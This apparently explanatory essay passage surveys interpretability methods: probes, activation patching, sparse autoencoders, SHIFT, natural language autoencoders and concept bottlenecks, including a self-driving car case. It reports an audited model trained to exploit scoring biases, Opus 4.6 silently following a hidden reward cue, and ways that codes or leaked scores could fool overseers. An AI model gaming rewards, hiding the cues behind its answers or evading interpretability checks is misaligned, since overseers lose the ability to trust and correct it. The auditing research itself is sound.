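| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probes easily detected where phrases began and ended, but removing this information didn't hurt the model's performance. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered performance by 32 points, far more than removing random directions did. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much removing the property affected performance.

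The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. Removing grammatical relations took out 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing that many random directions also left the model hardly able to predict anything. The result for phrases also has limits. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, accuracy started at 57.7%, and removing information about where phrases start or end lowered it by 0.8 or 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 or 0.4 for random directions. They suggest that an earlier part of the network may already have used the information about phrases.

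A probe can even find a feature that the network doesn't store. Long muzzles and missing collars usually occur together in the snowy photographs, so someone who knows only the muzzle length and whether there is a collar can guess correctly about snow for 86 of the 100 photographs. A probe trained on a network that stores only those two features would do equally well. If the investigator deleted everything that helps to predict snow, this would delete the muzzle and collar information. The network's verdicts would get worse, and the investigator could wrongly conclude that it had relied on snow.

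Elazar and colleagues check for this by giving the model the true value of the removed property and retraining the layers that follow. If accuracy recovers, losing that property is enough to explain the damage. In the wolf case, accuracy would not recover fully, because someone who knows only about the snow can reproduce just 86 of the snow-ignoring classifier's 100 verdicts. In BERT, accuracy returned to roughly its old level for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 73.8%.

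Activation patching replaces an internal value instead of deleting it. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs, x and x′, then runs it on x again with one internal value, *a*, copied from the run on x′. With m as some measure of the output, the effect of *a* is

effect(a) = m(x, with a copied from x′) − m(x)

Marks and colleagues give the example of a model continuing "The teacher" or "The teachers". The measure is log P("are") − log P("is"), so a large effect means that the copied value strongly influences which of the two verbs the model continues with.

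Patching uses a value that the model produced for a real input, whereas deletion can leave the network in a state that never occurs normally. But patching needs a second input that differs in the relevant feature, so someone has to suspect that feature first. It also has the same trouble with overdetermined verdicts as editing inputs one feature at a time.

### Sparse autoencoders

Patching works on any part of a network, but an investigator learns little from finding an influential part that nobody can interpret. Single neurons are a poor choice because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that tries to break activations down into parts with one meaning each. It writes an activation as

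activation = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + error

Each v is a fixed direction, f measures how strongly that direction is present in the current input, and b is a constant. Training reduces the squared error but also penalises the total of the f's, so only a few of them are above zero for any one input. No one specifies in advance which concepts the directions should represent. The autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained have 64 times as many directions as there are numbers in the activation.

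Researchers also call these directions features, though they are internal to the model rather than properties of the input. They come without names, so a person labels one by looking at the passages of text where it is strongest and the words it makes more likely.

Marks and colleagues tested this on Pythia-70M, a small language model, with sentences in which the verb has to agree with the subject. Fewer than 100 elements (internal features and error terms) accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This is encouraging, but some of what the model used was in the error terms, which nobody had interpreted. Deleting them from the main stream of activations that runs through the network severely disrupted the model's performance.

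### Removing gender from a profession classifier

The same paper applies the method to a classifier that had learned a shortcut. Marks and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. The researchers then tested the classifier on biographies of equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Its predictions matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession only 61.9% of the time.

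Their method for repairing it, called SHIFT, never uses a labelled biography of a male nurse or a female professor:

1. For each internal feature, estimate how much the classifier's error on the training data would change if that feature were zero. Testing every feature separately would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effects from the classifier's sensitivity to each one. Keep the features with large effects, of which there were 67.
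2. Have a person inspect each of these and judge whether it is relevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 to be irrelevant, such as features that promote female-associated language in biographies of women.
3. Set those 55 to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. If desired, retrain the altered classifier on the original data.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst of the four groups |
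|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 internal features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on the balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

If a classifier did not use gender, its predictions would match gender about 50% of the time on the balanced set. After SHIFT, the classifier came close to this, and after retraining it did about as well as a classifier trained on the balanced data with the correct labels. The equivalent step for the wolf photographs would be to set snow to zero, which turns the classifier that uses snow into the one that ignores it.

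Removing the features that people picked gave better accuracy on the worst group than removing features chosen by their measured effects. The researchers tested this by using the balanced data to find and remove the 55 internal features that contributed most to matching gender. The classifier matched profession just as often as when people picked the features, but its accuracy on the worst group was 62.9% instead of 76.0%. Removing 55 neurons chosen with the balanced data raised the match with profession to only 75.5%. The researchers gave up on having people judge neurons because essentially none of them were interpretable.

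SHIFT relied on some extra data. To interpret the features, the researchers looked at passages from a large general collection of text, which surely mentions some male nurses. They acknowledge that this is extra data, though unlabelled. It seems to matter fairly little here, because a feature that responds to "she" and "her" would look like gender even to someone who had only read biographies of female nurses. It would matter more if the intended and unintended features were hard to tell apart. A person can easily separate "female" from "nurse", but might not be able to separate a feature for "correct" from one for "looks correct to a clever overseer". In that case, SHIFT would leave them with much the same problem as before.

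The first step could also miss a cue. If other features are enough to produce the verdict "wolf" without snow, removing snow won't change the verdict, so a ranking by changed verdicts would give snow no credit. Marks and colleagues instead measured changes in the classifier's probabilities, which often shift a little even when the verdict doesn't. This makes redundant features less likely to be missed, but they can still fall below the cutoff.

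### What became of sparse autoencoders

The 2024 SHIFT result comes from a model with 70 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and a shortcut that was easy to recognise. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) studied the same biographies classifier using autoencoders specialised for one subject, since general ones can miss rare concepts. Its diagrams of the classifier still include error terms that affect the classification but no internal feature captures.

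The doubts are more serious for larger models. Barez and colleagues list the main ways sparse autoencoders fail. Some features never activate, others are duplicates, and one concept may be split across several features or absorbed into another. Retraining the same autoencoder from a different random start can also produce different features. This last problem matters a lot for an auditor, who might inspect 67 features from one autoencoder but would have seen a different list from another.

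In the clearest negative finding, a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help an automated investigator find the hidden cause of a model's behavior in any configuration. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Other researchers had trained this model to exploit supposed biases in the system that scores its answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The investigator succeeded if it discovered that the model had learned that these were scoring errors. The sparse autoencoder revealed features for particular quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

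An earlier study found that such investigators succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same documents as the model, but failed with one that had not been trained on the documents about scoring biases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the successful autoencoder may have helped largely by letting investigators search for incriminating training data. An auditor looking for an unsuspected cue would seldom have such data to train an autoencoder on.

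Anthropic is still working on the method. Its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) presents early work on "turn-averaged" sparse autoencoders and asks readers to treat it like a colleague's preliminary results.

### Turning activations into sentences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own method skips the list of unnamed directions and describes an activation in words. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

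1. Record an activation h from one layer of the model while it processes some text.
2. Insert h into the input of the first copy, the verbalizer, in place of a word, and have it write a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give only that description to the second copy, the reconstructor, which produces a list of numbers, ĥ.
4. Calculate the squared distance between h and ĥ.
5. Train both copies to make this distance small. The reconstructor learns to produce numbers closer to h, and the verbalizer gets higher rewards for descriptions that lead to a closer match.

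The score is the fraction of variance explained:

score = 1 − (average squared distance between h and ĥ) / (average squared distance between h and the mean activation)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 is what the reconstructor would get by always producing the mean activation.

Descriptions can score well without making sense. In some early runs, the text became garbled even as the score rose. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to imagine what a language model would be considering at that point in the text. This gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. According to Anthropic's own summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the explanations became more informative as reconstruction improved. The gains in the paper's tests were sometimes small. In one,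 the accuracy of the descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%.

One experiment resembles a hint test. The instructions to Claude Opus 4.6 contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user then asked for a random odd number. The model always gave an odd number without the formula, but almost always gave an even one with it, and never mentioned the reward. But the descriptions of its activations did mention that even numbers would earn a reward.

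To test whether this information affected the answer, the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and had the reconstructor turn both versions back into numbers. They then added the difference to the model's activations, much as in concept injection. The model gave odd numbers more often, and the edit worked better than adding a random list of numbers. This is good evidence that the model relied on a cue it had left out of its answer. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. In a similar experiment, they tried to change the planned rhyme in a poem from "rabbit" to "mouse" and succeeded only about half the time.

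The descriptions also helped explain a fault that nobody had planted. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. One message mentioned vodka, and the model answered in Russian. It still did so when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The descriptions had mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples.

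The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that investigators auditing the altered Haiku 3.5 with these descriptions found the underlying cause in 12% of runs without access to the training data, while those using conversation or sparse autoencoders almost never found it. This is an improvement, but the rate is still low. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had also extended the earlier study's marking scheme to credit evidence from model internals, which they say the original scheme undervalued. The choice of layer also mattered, because descriptions from a later layer mentioned particular quirks but not the scoring errors behind them.

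### Why a good reconstruction can come with a false description

The score applies to a whole description, so one false sentence may lower the score very little. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims, removing true ones damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but only on average. The Decoder reports that claims about the text the model was processing were accurate about 64% of the time for general topics and 24% for specific details such as quotations or numbers. False claims were usually close to the truth. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records named a particular source that the passage didn't mention. Such a description may still help the reconstructor because it identifies the right subject.

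The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. The researchers advise readers to look for themes and to give more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring words, since these were more often true. But the researchers could check only claims about the text. Auditors most want to check claims about what the model was "thinking", and nobody has known correct answers to compare those against.

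The two copies might also develop a private code, as a jointly trained selector and predictor can. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the reconstructor apparently did not rely on odd wording or word order.

These tests would not catch every mistake. Suppose the snow-ignoring classifier stores a single signal that is on when the muzzle is long and no collar is visible. The verbalizer could write "a snowy scene" whenever the signal is on and "bare ground" whenever it is off. The reconstructor would learn to turn "snowy" back into "on" and get a perfect score. Translating "a snowy scene" into French would make no difference. The description would correctly describe 86 of the 100 photographs, but it would name a feature that the classifier neither uses nor stores.

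Like a successful probe, a true description of an activation can show what the activation contains but not what the model does with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore generally treat the descriptions as a source of hypotheses and check them by other means. In one case, Opus 4.6 got 492 from a rigged calculator but reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and was relying on its own result. A separate analysis of how internal features affected the output supported this explanation.

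### Verdicts that pass through named concepts

A concept bottleneck builds the interpretation into the network itself, whereas probes, sparse autoencoders and descriptions are applied after training. One part of the network scores each concept on a list, and a final part calculates the verdict from those scores alone. For the wolf photographs, the list could be snow, muzzle and collar. An investigator can read the scores, change one by hand, and see whether the verdict changes.

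The main objection is leakage, in which the scores carry more information than their names suggest. Suppose the list contains only the muzzle and the collar, but developers train the whole network to reproduce the verdicts of the classifier that uses snow. The network could set the muzzle score to 0.91 for a long muzzle in snow and 0.90 for a long muzzle without it, with a similar difference for short ones. The final part of the network could then use the second decimal place to detect snow. Someone reading the scores would see "long muzzle" in both cases and not learn that snow affected the verdict. This works like a coded selection, except that the code is in the size of a score instead of the choice of feature.

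Rounding each score to 0 or 1 closes this channel and also gives a test for leakage. Someone who knows only the muzzle and the collar can reproduce at most 96 of the snow-using classifier's 100 verdicts, so a bottleneck that reproduces all 100 must be receiving information that its two concepts don't describe. Developers can also train the two parts separately, so that the final part can't learn a code. Each remedy may reduce accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete.

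Marks and colleagues tried a method of this kind on their biographies. The classifier's only inputs were measures of how closely the model's activations matched various named concepts. Its predictions matched profession 83.3% of the time, compared with 61.9% for the original classifier and 88.5% for SHIFT. They matched gender 60.1% of the time. Leakage could explain why that figure is above 50%, but so could concepts associated with men or women.

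### The traffic cone

Researchers at MIT and the self-driving car company Motional have tried a concept bottleneck, called Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), on a real car. They published the method in *Nature* in September 2026, and MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes how it works. The researchers inserted a module into the middle of the network that plans the car's path. The module converts the planner's internal state into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", and the final part of the planner has to use these concepts when it chooses a path. They trained the module on 130 million labelled examples of driving scenes, and also trained it to imitate the original planner's decisions.

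In the best-known case, a car kept stopping near a traffic cone. Tomov (2026) recounts in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the safety operator assumed the cone was the cause, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. CW-Net's display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was none. Tomov, a Motional engineer and one of the paper's authors, says the planner was "hallucinating" a vehicle because of its past training data.

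Removing the cone, an ordinary input edit, was enough to rule out the operator's theory. The concept display then suggested a better theory that nobody present had thought of. The display explains how the concept led to the braking, but not what in the scene triggered the concept. Finding that out would take more edits. The researchers ran a similar test when the car kept stopping near a passenger pick-up area and the display showed "close to another vehicle". The driver changed the car's position relative to the parked cars, the concept's score fell, and the car drove on.

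In a third case, the car stopped for a cyclist. The display indicated that the planner wasn't basing its decision on the cyclist, and the safety driver became more cautious. Later analysis found that the planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and that a separate emergency system had stopped the car. The car's behaviour alone would have suggested that the planner was working. A low score for a concept can also mean that the module is bad at detecting it, and the bicycle concept was one of the less accurate ones, so the later analysis was needed to confirm the planner's mistake.

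The researchers also tested whether the explanations helped people predict what the car would do. On a private track, they helped the safety driver do so in surprising situations. In larger online studies, ordinary participants watched real situations recorded on Las Vegas roads, and MIT News reports that the explanations significantly improved their predictions. They helped most when the car's behaviour was counterintuitive. This is the same kind of evidence as Mayne and colleagues' prediction test, and it shows that the explanations are useful. The claim that they are faithful rests on the network's design, because the final part can't choose a path without the concepts.

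That claim is strong for the car with CW-Net installed, as long as the scores don't leak, but weaker for the original planner. Tomov reports that adding CW-Net changed driving performance by less than 1% when the researchers compared it with leading planners, and he presents this as explainability without sacrificing performance. But two planners can drive almost equally well while using different features, just as the two wolf classifiers agree on 96 photographs. CW-Net reads the original planner's internal state, so it is more informative than an outside imitation. A company that keeps CW-Net in the car has a direct record of the concepts behind each decision. If the company removes it and puts the original planner on the road, someone still has to show that the planner brakes for the same reasons.
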